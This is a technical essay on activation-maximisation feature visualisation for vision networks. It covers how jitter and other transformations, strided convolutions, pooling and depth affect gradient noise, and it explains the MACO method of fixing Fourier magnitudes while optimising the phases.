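A random shift, or jitter, is the easiest case to calculate. Shifting a wave of frequency $f$ (in cycles per pixel) by $s$ pixels turns its phase by $2\pi f s$. For a row of alternating pixels, a shift of one pixel is half a turn, so it swaps light and dark. If a neuron computes a weighted sum of pixels, the wave's contribution to that sum changes sign. Averaged over shifts of $-1$, 0 and 1, the strength of the contribution falls to the fraction

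$$\left|\frac{1 + 2\cos(2\pi f)}{3}\right|$$

This is 33 per cent for alternating pixels, 80 per cent for a wave that repeats every eight pixels, and 99 per cent for one that repeats every 32.

Jitter can also weaken the response to fine patterns when the objective is the sum of a whole channel's activations. Strided convolutions, which skip positions, and pooling layers sample the image on a coarser grid, and fine patterns can raise the response by lining up with that grid. Jitter shifts the image and breaks this alignment. If the network treated every position alike, the shift would only move the channel's grid of activations and barely change their sum.

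Rotation and scaling move points near the edges of the image further than points near the centre. A rotation of five degrees moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by almost nine pixels. Enlarging the image by 5 per cent moves the same point by five pixels and slightly lowers every frequency. Both operations usually compute new pixels by averaging old ones, which blurs the finest patterns. For example, a new pixel halfway between pixels with values of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.5.

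Unlike a roughness penalty, transformation robustness doesn't suppress patterns just for being fine. If a unit responds to fur at any position and orientation, shifted fur still excites it and the gradient keeps building fur. The method works less well for narrowly selective units. If a unit responds only to lines within a couple of degrees of vertical, rotating the image by up to ten degrees weakens the very pattern a researcher would want to see.

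In both Lucid's tutorial and the MACO paper, the transformations lowered the response considerably. The tutorial optimises one GoogLeNet channel without transformations and reaches a response of 2,420. A small jitter alone lowers this to 1,853, and a full set of transformations lowers it to 1,196. Fel and colleagues applied the Fourier method to FlexiViT and obtained an average logit of 12.4 without transformations and 3.2 with them. Some of the drop is unavoidable because Lucid reports the response to the transformed image, which is rarely in the best position. But a drop would also be expected if much of the original response came from patterns that depended on exact alignment.

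### Thirteen settings

The exact transformations differ even among recipes from the same source. The table compares the settings used for most pictures in *Feature Visualization* with those in Lucid's tutorial and in Lucid's notebook for the article's figures.

| Step | Article | Tutorial | Figure notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad the edges | 16 pixels | 16 pixels | 2 pixels |
| Jitter | up to 16 pixels | up to 8 pixels | up to 1 pixel |
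| Scale | 5 factors, 0.95 to 1.05 | 40 factors, 0.80 to 1.19 | 21 factors, 0.91 to 1.10 |
| Rotate | −5 to 5 degrees | −10 to 9 degrees | −5 to 5 degrees |
| Jitter again | up to 8 pixels | up to 2 pixels | none |
| Crop | remove the padding | none | none |

The angles can be drawn in different ways. The tutorial's list repeats small angles, so about 69 per cent of its draws fall between −2 and 1 degrees.

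Anyone who follows the article's recipe must choose the padding width, the two jitters, the scale factors, the angles and the order of the operations. For the image, they must choose an exponent for $w$, a spread for the random start and whether to decorrelate the colours. They must also choose the image size, the optimiser, the step size and the number of steps. That makes thirteen choices, not counting any penalties. If each had only three reasonable values, there would be about 1.6 million combinations.

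The number of steps affects how much high-frequency content gets into the image. The article used 2,560 steps and the tutorial 512.

Few of these values follow from theory. Fel and colleagues call it common knowledge that deeper networks need more and larger transformations, so the settings have to change with the network. Their baseline used ten transformations from Lucid, whereas MACO uses two.

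### Choosing settings by eye

With this many settings and no agreed measure of quality, people usually keep whatever makes the picture look right. A picture looks right when it resembles something the viewer recognises or already expects. Suppose a researcher believes that a unit detects wheels and tries twenty settings. One produces round shapes and the other nineteen produce a muddle. If the researcher keeps the picture with round shapes because it fits the belief, it isn't independent evidence for that belief, even though the shapes came from the network's gradient.

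The problem is smaller when many units share the same settings. Most images in *Feature Visualization* do, so nobody could adjust the settings to make one particular channel's image look better. The viewer's taste then influences only the images' general style, for example by favouring smooth shapes and clear objects over textures. That preference may still mislead readers about a network that relies heavily on texture.

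*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) is a recent example of tuning by eye. It applies much of the 2017 recipe to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model that generates a picture by removing noise step by step from a compressed version called the latent. Szokalski and Modrzejewski optimised the latent to excite either a single channel of one layer or a feature that a sparse autoencoder had found in that layer. Each run started from a picture the model had generated with that channel or feature artificially amplified.

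Their method scales the gradient instead of the image. At every step, it takes the gradient's Fourier transform, divides each component by its frequency $f$, and transforms the result back. Under plain gradient ascent, this would equal the Fourier method with $w = 1/\sqrt{f}$, because that method applies $w$ twice in each update. But they use Adam, which rescales the filtered gradient again for each value of the latent, so the two methods match only roughly.

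They tuned one group of settings at a time on the first 30 channels and the first 30 features, and replaced a setting only when another one looked better. The gradient filter, for instance, looked better on four of six channels, equally good on one, and worse on one, where the filtered picture looked washed out. They settled on a jitter of 1, rotations of up to five degrees, a scale factor of 1.1 and a step size of 0.05. All four values match the constants in Lucid's figure notebook, even though that notebook visualises an image classifier from 2014.

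Feature 14 illustrates the difficulty. With weak regularisation, its picture was a muddy texture that looked a bit like a crowd. Stronger transformations turned it into a clean structure that looked like cables, which also appeared in the feature's dataset examples. Szokalski and Modrzejewski suggest that the transformations helped the optimiser escape an uninterpretable local peak. The dataset examples support this explanation, and it may well be right, but they were also part of the comparison during tuning. Anyone who has seen cables in them will tend to prefer the setting that produces cables, so the match is weaker evidence than it would be if somebody had fixed the settings before looking at the examples.

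They also made each picture with and without extra noise added to the latent and reported the better one, which gave every feature two chances to look meaningful.

Some of their choices reduce the risk. The two features they discuss at greatest length, one for diagonal compositions and one for human figures, were not among the 30 used for tuning. While tuning the starting pictures, they also saw a house-like shape for one channel, but dismissed it as an artefact when they found the same shape for unrelated channels with the same random seed. Running the same settings and seed on unrelated units is an easy test that would suit any of these methods. A stricter test would be to fix all settings on one group of units, show every picture from a second group, and ask people to predict which photographs excite each unit.

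### The recipe on vision transformers

The recipe also remains in use for image classifiers. In 2025, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* applied one framework to three convolutional networks and to ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with about 86 million weights. The framework starts from random Fourier coefficients and runs 1,000 steps with random transformations such as jitter, scaling and rotation. For a channel in the transformer, it combines that channel's activations over all tokens.

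The paper credits the Fourier coordinates with suppressing high-frequency noise, but its formula for the image, $x=\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z)$, omits the scales $w$. By the derivation above, the coordinates can't have this effect without the scales under plain gradient ascent, the update given in the paper's algorithm. If every $w_k$ equals 1, every frequency moves in proportion to its own gradient, as it does in pixel coordinates apart from the overall step size. Either the software contains a scaling that the formula leaves out, or the improvement comes from the transformations.

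The pictures for ViT-B/16 were more abstract and diffuse than those for the convolutional networks. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* acknowledges that the optimisation gets harder as networks grow, especially for large vision transformers, and suggests learned priors as one possible remedy.

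## Why these methods fail on deeper networks

The scaling in the Fourier method slows the growth of fine patterns, but they can still build up if the gradient towards them is strong or persistent. Part of that gradient comes from the steps where a network downsamples its activations. These steps produce noise even in fairly shallow networks, so they don't by themselves explain why the pictures got worse as networks got deeper. The usual explanation is depth itself, but there is little evidence for it.

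### Checkerboards in the gradient

Olah and colleagues wrote in *Feature Visualization* that they did not fully understand why the high-frequency patterns form, but that strided convolutions and pooling seemed to be an important cause. A single row of pixels can show how a strided convolution contributes.

If a filter adds up three neighbouring pixels and the objective is the sum of all its outputs, the gradient at each pixel is the number of sums that pixel enters. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the ends enters three sums, so the gradient there is 3. With a stride of 2, the filter moves two pixels at a time, and neighbouring windows share only one pixel. The shared pixels enter two sums and the pixels between them enter one, so the gradient alternates 2, 1, 2, 1 along the row, which is the finest pattern a row of pixels can hold. This pattern comes from the stride, because the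 filter's three weights are equal and the gradient doesn't depend on the image.

If a second layer of the same kind sits on top, backpropagation reaches the first layer with a gradient that is already uneven. A pixel that enters one sum takes over that sum's gradient, and a pixel that enters two adds both. The unevenness grows with each layer:

| Strided layers | Repeating pattern in the gradient | Largest value divided by smallest |
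|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3, 2, 3, 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4, 3, 5, 2, 5, 3, 4, 1 | 5 |

The pixel-by-pixel alternation stays just as strong relative to the average, and each extra layer adds a coarser pattern on top. In two dimensions, the result looks like a checkerboard.

Filters in a trained network have unequal weights. If a one-dimensional filter has weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ and a stride of 2, the gradient after one layer alternates between $a+c$ and $b$. It is even only if $b = a + c$, which ordinary training doesn't enforce. In a two-dimensional example from *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), a two-by-two filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1 moves across a 16-by-16 image with a stride of 2. The windows don't overlap, so exactly one weight applies to each pixel, and the gradient is the filter repeated 64 times.

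Max-pooling also causes unevenness, because it passes the gradient back only to the largest value in each window. Suppose a row holds the pairs (0.2, 0.9), (0.5, 0.4), (0.3, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.1). The gradient of the summed maxima is 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, whereas averaging each pair would give 0.5 everywhere. Three rounds of max-pooling with nothing in between would leave a gradient of 1 at one position in eight and 0 at the others. In a real network, the convolutions between pooling steps spread the gradient out again.

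A strided filter favours the same pixels at every optimisation step, so its pattern builds up in the image unless jitter keeps moving the image relative to the grid. The positions that max-pooling favours depend on the image and can change between steps.

### Measuring the gradient layer by layer

Most measurements of this effect come from research on saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel of a photograph affects a class score. A basic saliency map is the same gradient that activation maximisation follows, computed once for that photograph.

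In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) followed this gradient backwards through ResNet50V2, a revised 50-layer ResNet. At each layer they took its Fourier transform, averaged the magnitudes over all orientations, and fitted a straight line to magnitude against frequency. A flatter line means more high-frequency content. The line became flatter at each step that shrinks the grid and hardly changed across the layers in between. An untrained ResNet-50 gave much the same profile, so the effect does not depend on what the network has learned. Replacing the shrinking steps with average pooling reduced the high-frequency content.

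VGG16 showed the same jumps, and its trained convolutions smoothed the gradient between them. Max-pooling with a stride of 1, which does not shrink the grid, added less high-frequency content than with a stride of 2. Increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little further difference.

Muzellec and colleagues mainly blame max-pooling, but in the ResNet they also replaced the strided convolutions, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. They also warn that slopes from grids of different sizes are not comparable, so a jump in slope across a step that shrinks the grid is hard to interpret. The difference between max-pooling and average pooling at the same layer is safer evidence, as are the roughly constant slopes within each block.

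*Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) disagrees about which way of shrinking the grids is more harmful. It found that saliency maps got worse at every change of grid size in ResNet-50 but not in VGG-16. It suggests this is because ResNet-50 max-pools only once, near the input, and otherwise shrinks its grids without pooling, which would make VGG's pooling the less harmful method.

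Noise can also arise without many layers. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) used an 18-layer ResNet and found that the max-pooling step near its input alone produced "unusable noisy saliency maps", so that step was removed for all the experiments.

### The link with adversarial examples

The gradient is exact, so a checkerboard in it is not an error. Adding a faint checkerboard to the image does raise the response, and adversarial attacks exploit the same fact.

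A VGG input has 150,528 colour values. Suppose the gradient of a logit has an average size of 0.01 per value, and an attacker changes every value by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raises the logit. Each change adds only 0.0001 to the logit, but together they add about 15. Nobody would notice such a change in a photograph. Activation maximisation follows the same gradient, but it usually starts from noise, and nothing makes it stop while the change is small. Zhu and Cangelosi's *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* uses the method both to visualise units and to generate adversarial examples.

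Adversarial training makes a network harder to attack. Ordinary training chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss $\ell$, the penalty for wrong answers, over images $x$ with labels $y$. Adversarial training first lets an attacker add the most harmful change $\delta$ of limited size to each image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

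The unit with weight 1 for a low frequency and 3 for a high one illustrates why adversarial training should reduce noise. For a photograph-like image with components 10 and 1, its response is 13, of which the high frequency supplies 3. An attacker limited to a change of norm 1 can lower the response by the norm of the weights, $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.2$, or 24 per cent. Without the high-frequency weight, the response would be 10 and the attacker could lower it by only 1, or 10 per cent. Adversarial training tends to shrink the high-frequency weight because it contributes little to the response on photographs but accounts for most of the reduction an attacker can cause.

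Experiments fit this reasoning. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) compares images optimised for components of standard and adversarially trained networks. Direct optimisation often failed to produce recognisable features on the standard networks, but it did produce them on the robust ones, without a penalty, blur or other regularisation. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) uses gradient ascent on one robust classifier to generate images and perform several related tasks.

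Cleaner gradients also appear without adversarial training. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019), Kaur, Cohen and Lipton found them under randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its predictions over many noisy copies of the image. Clean gradients may not even require much robustness. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) describes a 2020 experiment in which training against a weak attacker gave little or no protection but still gave clean gradients. The same paper says the exact principle linking robustness to clean gradients is unclear.

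Adversarial training can produce cleaner pictures by changing the weights while leaving strides and pooling layers in place, so these downsampling steps can't be the whole cause of the noise. They make fine patterns easy to exploit, and the learned weights determine how much a response depends on those patterns. However, clean pictures from an adversarially trained network don't show what a standard network of the same design has learned.

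### Is the noise informative?

Researchers disagree about whether noise in the gradient carries information about the network. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) reviews the main hypotheses. One is that noisy maps accurately show what the network is doing. Another is that the noise comes from ReLU and max-pooling, which divide the space of images into regions with different gradients, so the gradient changes abruptly for no meaningful reason.

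Muzellec and colleagues filtered high frequencies out of the gradient and used what remained to predict how the network's output changes when the image changes slightly. The predictions were nearly as good as with the full gradient, so they treat the high frequencies as noise. That result holds for the image changes they tried, but an optimiser can make other changes, including exactly the fine patterns that the filter removes.

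*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) takes the opposite view, that noise in the gradient reflects the network's own reliance on high-frequency information. Its theorem relates the spectrum of the gradient, treated as an image, to the spectrum of the network, treated as a function. High frequencies in the gradient are fine detail, while high frequencies in the network mean that its output changes quickly as the input changes. If neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as they are in photographs, more high-frequency content in the network means more in the gradient.

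The function's spectrum also helps explain why averaging cleans up gradients. If the response contains a component $\sin(\omega x)$, its derivative is $\omega\cos(\omega x)$, so taking the gradient amplifies each component in proportion to its frequency $\omega$. Averaging over random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the same component by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$, which suppresses high frequencies far more than low ones. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves general versions of both statements. Randomised smoothing averages over noise, and the Fourier method's random transformations do something similar with shifts and rotations.

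The two views are partly compatible. An untrained network has not learned to rely on anything, so its noisy gradient must come from its design and random weights. Training can add a learned dependence on fine patterns, but, as with the bell pepper noise, that dependence need not matter for photographs.

### The spectrum of the Fourier method's images

A measurement of finished images, rather than gradients, motivated MACO. Fel and colleagues used the Fourier method to generate ten images maximising each of a ViT's 1,000 ImageNet logits. They computed the magnitude of every wave in each image and averaged these magnitudes over the whole set, then did the same for all the ImageNet training photographs. Because they averaged magnitudes rather than the images themselves, fine patterns in different positions could not cancel out.

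The optimised images had far more energy in the high frequencies than the photographs did. Fel and colleagues show this with a pair of averaged spectra but don't quantify the difference. They also say they saw no such excess in older networks such as VGG or LeNet, a small 1990s network for reading digits.

One proposed explanation is that boosting low frequencies may stop working when a network is too deep, eventually letting high frequencies through. The paper that proposes this presents it as a conjecture ("we argue that this may come from"), and its spectra don't test it. They show that the method let high frequencies through on one ViT, but not which property of the ViT was responsible. Depth might make the high-frequency gradient strong or persistent enough to overcome the boost, but so might other properties of a network.

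The conjecture also fits poorly with evidence that vision transformers (ViTs), whose optimised images were full of fine detail, rely comparatively little on such detail in photographs. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues found that filtering the gradient helped less on a ViT than on convolutional networks, which they attribute partly to the ViT's smoother gradients. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) removed high frequencies from ImageNet photographs and found that the accuracy of ResNets dropped sharply while that of ViTs held up well.

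One possible reason is that the optimiser works mostly on images unlike any photograph, where the gradient may behave differently. Another is that the push towards fine detail is weak but persistent. Recording the gradient's spectrum during optimisation, on both VGG and a ViT, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Depth or architecture?

VGG, ResNet and ViT differ in much more than their number of layers:

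| | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 16 with weights | 50 with weights | 12 blocks |
| Residual connections | no | yes | yes |
| How the grid shrinks | five max-pooling steps | four strided steps, one max-pooling step | one cut into 16-pixel patches |
| Normalisation | none in the original | over a batch of images | within each token |

Normalisation rescales activations to a standard average and spread. Training data can also differ, since ViTs often train first on collections much larger than ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs.

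The depth of a ViT depends on what one counts as a layer. ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks, fewer than the 16 layers of VGG16, but each block applies about four sets of weights in sequence, so it can also be counted as having about 48 layers.

ViT cuts an image into 16-pixel patches and multiplies each by the same weights, which is equivalent to a convolution with a 16-pixel filter and a stride of 16. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that ViT gradients are smoother because transformers have no max-pooling or striding, but this step has a stride. As in the two-by-two example, the windows don't overlap, so the gradient on the pixels is a patchwork of combined filters, and nothing in this step smooths the seams. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), the paper that introduced ViT, found that the main components of these filters resemble building blocks for the fine structure within a patch, so a gradient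 passing through them can contain fine detail.

Residual connections also matter, but their effect doesn't always support the explanation based on depth. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) studied how similar a network's gradients are at two different inputs. In a plain network with $L$ layers of ReLUs and random starting weights, the correlation falls as $1/2^L$, which for 16 layers is about 0.00002. With residual connections and batch normalisation, it falls only as $1/\sqrt{L}$, so a 100-layer network still has a correlation of about 0.1. On this measure, a very deep ResNet has more orderly gradients than a plain network as deep as VGG16.

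This analysis compares gradients across inputs rather than neighbouring pixels within one gradient, so it does not directly measure noise in a picture. The theory covers fully connected networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the disorder to decrease as a network trains. Still, their result shows that more layers do not always mean more disordered gradients.

Most of the gradient in a ResNet also travels through fewer layers than the network's nominal depth suggests. *Wider or Deeper* (2016) tested random sets of residual blocks, letting the gradient pass only through the trained layers in those blocks and only through the shortcuts everywhere else. In ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, the gradients that reached the input by long paths were much smaller than those that took short paths. A 152-layer ResNet may therefore behave, for this purpose, like a much shallower network.

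Comparing networks within one family would be the cleanest test of depth. ResNets from 18 to 152 layers all halve the image's width and height five times, and the deeper ones only add layers between those steps. ResNet-152 should therefore be much noisier than ResNet-18 if depth is the main source of noise, but hardly noisier if the shrinking grid is. The flat stretches in ResNet50V2 favour the shrinking grid, but they come from a single network. Muzellec and colleagues also compared several ResNetV2 networks and found that each needed a different cut-off frequency for the best saliency maps. However, the best cut-off also changed with the saliency method on the same network, so these differences don't isolate the effect of depth.

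The number of shrinking steps can't explain the whole pattern either. VGG16 and ResNet-50 both have five, yet the Fourier method is reputed to work on VGG16 and fail on ResNet-50. The kind of step may matter. Where a ResNet changes its grid size, the shortcut uses a one-by-one filter with a stride of 2, which reads only one position in four. Along that path, the gradient is exactly zero at the other three. VGG16 has no such step. This would fit the finding that ResNet-50's saliency maps get worse at every change of grid size and VGG16's don't, but nobody in these studies tested it by replacing only the shortcuts.

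Human experiments give little support to the idea that depth itself makes these methods fail. Fel and colleagues found that people had more difficulty interpreting units of a ViT than those of VGG16 or ResNet50, but found no significant difference between the latter two, which have 16 and 50 layers. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested nine networks with human participants and found no effect of model size or dataset size, although the newest networks seemed less interpretable than older ones. Both studies measured what people could learn from visualisations, not how noisy the visualisations were. The results suggest a change between generations of networks rather than a steady decline with depth.

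There is therefore good evidence that grid-shrinking steps are one cause of noise, but the evidence that depth itself causes it is mostly a correlation across networks that differ in many other ways. None of these studies tested depth directly by running the Fourier method with fixed settings on ResNets of every standard depth and several sizes of ViT, then comparing the spectra of the images.

### Which parts of a transformer give readable pictures?

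Within one transformer, whether a visualisation works can depend on which unit is chosen. Each block of a ViT has two main parts, attention and feed-forward. In the attention part, every token produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the other's value the first token takes in. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. In ViT-B/16, it expands the token from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, and reduces the result to 768 numbers.

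Ghiasi and colleagues maximised one entry of such a list at a time, summed over all patches. They combined a total variation penalty with jitter of up to 32 pixels, random colour changes and noise that faded out over 400 steps. At every step, they averaged over eight altered copies of the image.

For keys, queries and values, activation maximisation produced high-frequency patterns that looked like adversarial noise. For the 3,072 activations after GELU, it produced readable pictures in all 12 blocks, from edges and textures in early blocks to whole objects in late ones. One feature in the fifth block gave a gravel-like picture. The photograph that activated it most showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and the feature responded to the pebbles, not the lizard. Ghiasi and colleagues applied the method to 38 transformer models, including several variants of ViT.

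These results make it unlikely that depth is the main cause. A key and a feed-forward feature in the same block lie at almost the same depth, and their gradients pass back through the same earlier blocks. The results also show that ordinary penalties and transformations can work on a transformer. Fel and colleagues write that the 2017 method fails on modern networks no matter how many transformations one applies. However, they measured logits, while Ghiasi and colleagues visualised features inside the network.

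A similar approach can produce class images from transformers. *Plug-In Inversion* (2022), from largely the same group, tuned one set of settings on ResNet-50 and used it unchanged on ViTs and other networks. It runs seven stages of 400 steps each, gradually enlarging the part of the image it optimises. At each step it averages over 32 altered copies, far more than the 2017 recipe does.

Depth does have some effect in Ghiasi and colleagues' results. Their method failed on 768-number lists, but the pictures from early blocks were still roughly meaningful, unlike those from deep blocks. They explain this by saying that deep blocks have to represent many more concepts than there are numbers in the list, so each number takes part in several concepts. In their view, the wider feed-forward layer has room to separate the concepts.

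That is a hypothesis, and another difference could produce the same result. Attention depends only on the dot product of a query and a key, and rotating both in the same way leaves it unchanged: $(Rq)\cdot(Rk) = q\cdot k$. A single entry of a key therefore has no special role and need not have a meaning of its own. In the feed-forward layers, GELU acts on each of the 3,072 numbers separately, so individual entries do matter. Keys and feed-forward features therefore differ both in width and in the role of single entries. To separate the two effects, one could visualise combinations of entries in the keys, or compare feed-forward layers of different widths.

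### ConvNeXt and large transformers

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) used the Fourier method and MACO to make class pictures for newer and larger networks, including ResNet50, DenseNet121, ConvNeXt-base and two large vision transformers (ViTs). ConvNeXt is a convolutional network from 2022 whose design borrows from ViTs. Both methods tended to fill the image with repeated patterns, and the pictures from most methods were harder to interpret on ConvNeXt and the ViTs. Görgün and colleagues were introducing a competing method, but other researchers had also reported diffuse Fourier pictures for a ViT.

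Repetition is a different fault from high-frequency noise. An image tiled with dog faces can have a fairly natural spectrum and still look nothing like a photograph of a dog. The repetition can also be explained without depth. ResNet-50 averages each channel of its last grid over 49 positions before it computes the logits. A motif at one position contributes only a forty-ninth of what it would if it filled the grid, so copying it everywhere increases the activation being maximised.

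ViTs may learn a step similar to average pooling. Ghiasi and colleagues took the classification head of ViT-B/16, which normally predicts the class from one special token, and applied it to individual patch tokens instead. It still classified 76 per cent of photographs correctly on average, compared with 84 per cent normally. They concluded that the last block mixes information from all patches much as average pooling does.

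The two large ViTs both have 24 blocks but use patches of 16 and 32 pixels, so they can be compared at equal depth. CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, assigned the intended class to 10 per cent of the Fourier pictures for the 32-pixel network and under 2 per cent for the 16-pixel one. When the visualised networks classified their own pictures, the order reversed, with 17 per cent correct for the 32-pixel network and 25 per cent for the 16-pixel one. Patch size, or something that varies with it, seems to affect the pictures even at equal depth, but which network does better depends on the measure.

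## MACO: fixing the magnitudes and optimising the phases

MACO (Magnitude Constrained Optimization) fixes the magnitude of each frequency component in the image at its average in natural photographs, and lets the optimiser change only the phases. High frequencies therefore cannot grow during optimisation, whereas the Fourier method only slows their growth. Fel and colleagues present this as replacing regularisation, which discourages unwanted images, with a hard constraint that excludes them.

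### The procedure

For a unit with response $L$, MACO works like this:

1. Take the Fourier transform of every photograph in a large collection such as ImageNet, keep only the magnitudes, and average them: $r = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$, where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection. One such calculation serves for every unit and network.
2. Choose a random phase $\varphi$ for every wave.
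3. Form the image $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})$.
4. Add random noise to each pixel, drawn evenly from −0.1 to 0.1.
5. Cut out a random part of the image and resize it to the network's input size. The crop's size comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 25 per cent and a spread of 10.
6. Compute the response and its gradient with respect to $\varphi$, then update $\varphi$ and leave $r$ alone.
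7. Return to step 3, for 256 rounds in all.

As a single formula, with $\tau$ for the noise and crop, MACO looks for

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[L\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(re^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big]$$

This is the Fourier method's objective with $re^{i\varphi}$ in place of $w\odot z$. Here $r$ sets the strength of each wave, whereas $w$ in the Fourier method only sets how fast the wave grows.

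Fixing the magnitudes halves the number of values the optimiser adjusts. A 512 by 512 pixel colour image has 786,432 values, which correspond to roughly 393,000 magnitudes and as many phases.

The update uses NAdam, a variant of Adam with look-ahead momentum, and a learning rate of 1.0. As with Adam, a steady gradient produces steps about the size of the learning rate, so each step turns a phase by about one radian, or 57 degrees. That would be far too large for a pixel value between 0 and 1, but a phase repeats every 6.28 radians, so it can't drift to an extreme value.

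### Why no frequency can gain energy

Let $c = re^{i\varphi}$ be the coefficient of one wave, and let $g = |g|e^{i\gamma}$ be the gradient of the response $L$ with respect to $c$. The gradient points in the direction in which moving $c$ raises $L$ fastest. Its phase $\gamma$ is the ideal phase for the wave, given the rest of the image.

A small change $d\varphi$ moves the coefficient by $ire^{i\varphi}\,d\varphi$, at a right angle to $c$ itself. Only the part of this movement that lies along $g$ changes the response, so

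$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\varphi} = \mathrm{Re}\big(\bar g\cdot ire^{i\varphi}\big) = r\,|g|\,\sin(\gamma-\varphi)$$

Here $\bar g$ is the complex conjugate of $g$, and $\mathrm{Re}$ denotes the real part. The difference $\gamma-\varphi$ measures how far the wave is out of phase. The gradient is strongest when the wave is a quarter-turn out of phase and is zero when the wave is in phase.

If the magnitude were optimised too, it would have its own gradient, $|g|\cos(\gamma-\varphi)$, and a wave that was nearly in step would keep growing. That is how noise builds up in the other methods. MACO doesn't use this gradient, so each coefficient only moves around a circle of radius $r$, and the wave's energy stays at $r^2$. A gradient 300 times stronger may bring the wave into step sooner, but neither it nor more steps can make the wave stronger.

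The factor $r$ in the formula also means that plain gradient ascent changes the phases of weak waves more slowly than those of strong ones. NAdam largely removes this difference because it rescales the gradient of each phase separately.

### The linear unit again

The unit used as an example in earlier sections has weight 1 for a low-frequency wave and 3 for a high-frequency one. Suppose that natural photographs give these waves magnitudes of 10 and 1. If $\delta$ is the angle by which each wave is out of step, the response is

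$$L = 10\cos\delta_{\text{low}} + 3\cos\delta_{\text{high}}$$

The table follows plain gradient ascent on the phases with a step size of 0.05, from a start at which both waves are a quarter of a turn out:

| Steps | Low wave out by | High wave out by | Response | High-frequency share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 90° | 0 | 1% |
| 5 | 5° | 50° | 11.9 | 1% |
| 10 | 0° | 24° | 12.8 | 1% |
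| Limit | 0° | 0° | 13 | 1% |

A norm constraint with the same total energy as MACO allows a response of 31.8, but reaching it puts 90 per cent of the energy into the high frequency. MACO reaches only 41 per cent of that response.

How much response a unit loses depends on its weights. With all waves in step, a linear unit responds with $\sum r_k|g_k|$, where $k$ runs over the waves. The best response under a norm constraint is $\sqrt{\sum r_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum|g_k|^2}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first is never larger than the second, and they are equal only if the unit's weights are proportional to the natural magnitudes. A unit with weights of 10 and 1 would therefore get the same image from both methods. The loss grows as the weights depart from the spectrum of the average photograph. Some units may depart from it for good reason, and a later section covers whether MACO can show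 what they detect.

Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the norm. According to Parseval's theorem, an image of $N$ pixels has energy

$$\|x\|^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k r_k^2$$

and the phases don't appear on the right-hand side. A norm constraint doesn't fix the magnitudes in return: in the two-wave example, (10, 1) and (3.18, 9.53) have the same norm and opposite kinds of spectrum. For the 512-pixel colour image, a norm constraint removes one degree of freedom out of 786,432, while MACO removes about half of them.

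### What the noise and the crop do

MACO uses only two transformations, but one of them, a random crop, has two effects. It shifts the image, as jitter does, and rescales it, because the crop's size varies. MACO does not rotate the image. About two thirds of the crops have sizes between 15 and 35 per cent. If size means width, the largest of these are 2.3 times as wide as the smallest, a far greater range of scales than the 0.95 to 1.05 used for most pictures in *Feature Visualization*.

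In a deep network, the added noise averages the gradient over many nearby images, which damps the parts of the gradient that change quickly with the input (see the previous section). The noise would make no difference to a linear unit, whose gradient is the same for every image.

The crop also changes which frequencies reach the network. Suppose again that the size refers to the width, and that the network takes images 224 pixels wide. The average crop from a 512-pixel image is 128 pixels wide, and resizing enlarges it 1.75 times. A wave with 40 cycles across the whole image has 10 across the crop, and one with a single cycle appears only as a gradual change. The finest wave has 256 cycles across the image and 64 across the crop. The network's input can hold up to 112, so it receives almost nothing between 64 and 112 cycles. This protects against noise independently of the magnitude constraint,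 and it would help the Fourier method too.

Enlarging a crop preserves the general shape of the spectrum. If magnitude is inversely proportional to frequency, a wave with 4 cycles across the image is ten times as strong as one with 40. In a crop a quarter as wide, these waves have 1 and 10 cycles, and the first is still ten times as strong as the second.

However, MACO fixes the magnitudes of the whole image, not of each crop. The constraint determines the total energy in a band of similar frequencies, but not where that energy lies in the image. With suitable phases, nearly all the fine detail can gather in one region and leave the rest smooth, as in a photograph of a bird against a clear sky. A crop a quarter as wide and a quarter as high as the image covers a sixteenth of its area, so in the extreme case it could contain sixteen times the high-frequency energy it would have if that energy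 were spread evenly. The optimiser therefore has some room to make fine patterns stronger than those in a typical photograph. The benefit is limited because crops are placed randomly, so most would miss the detailed region.

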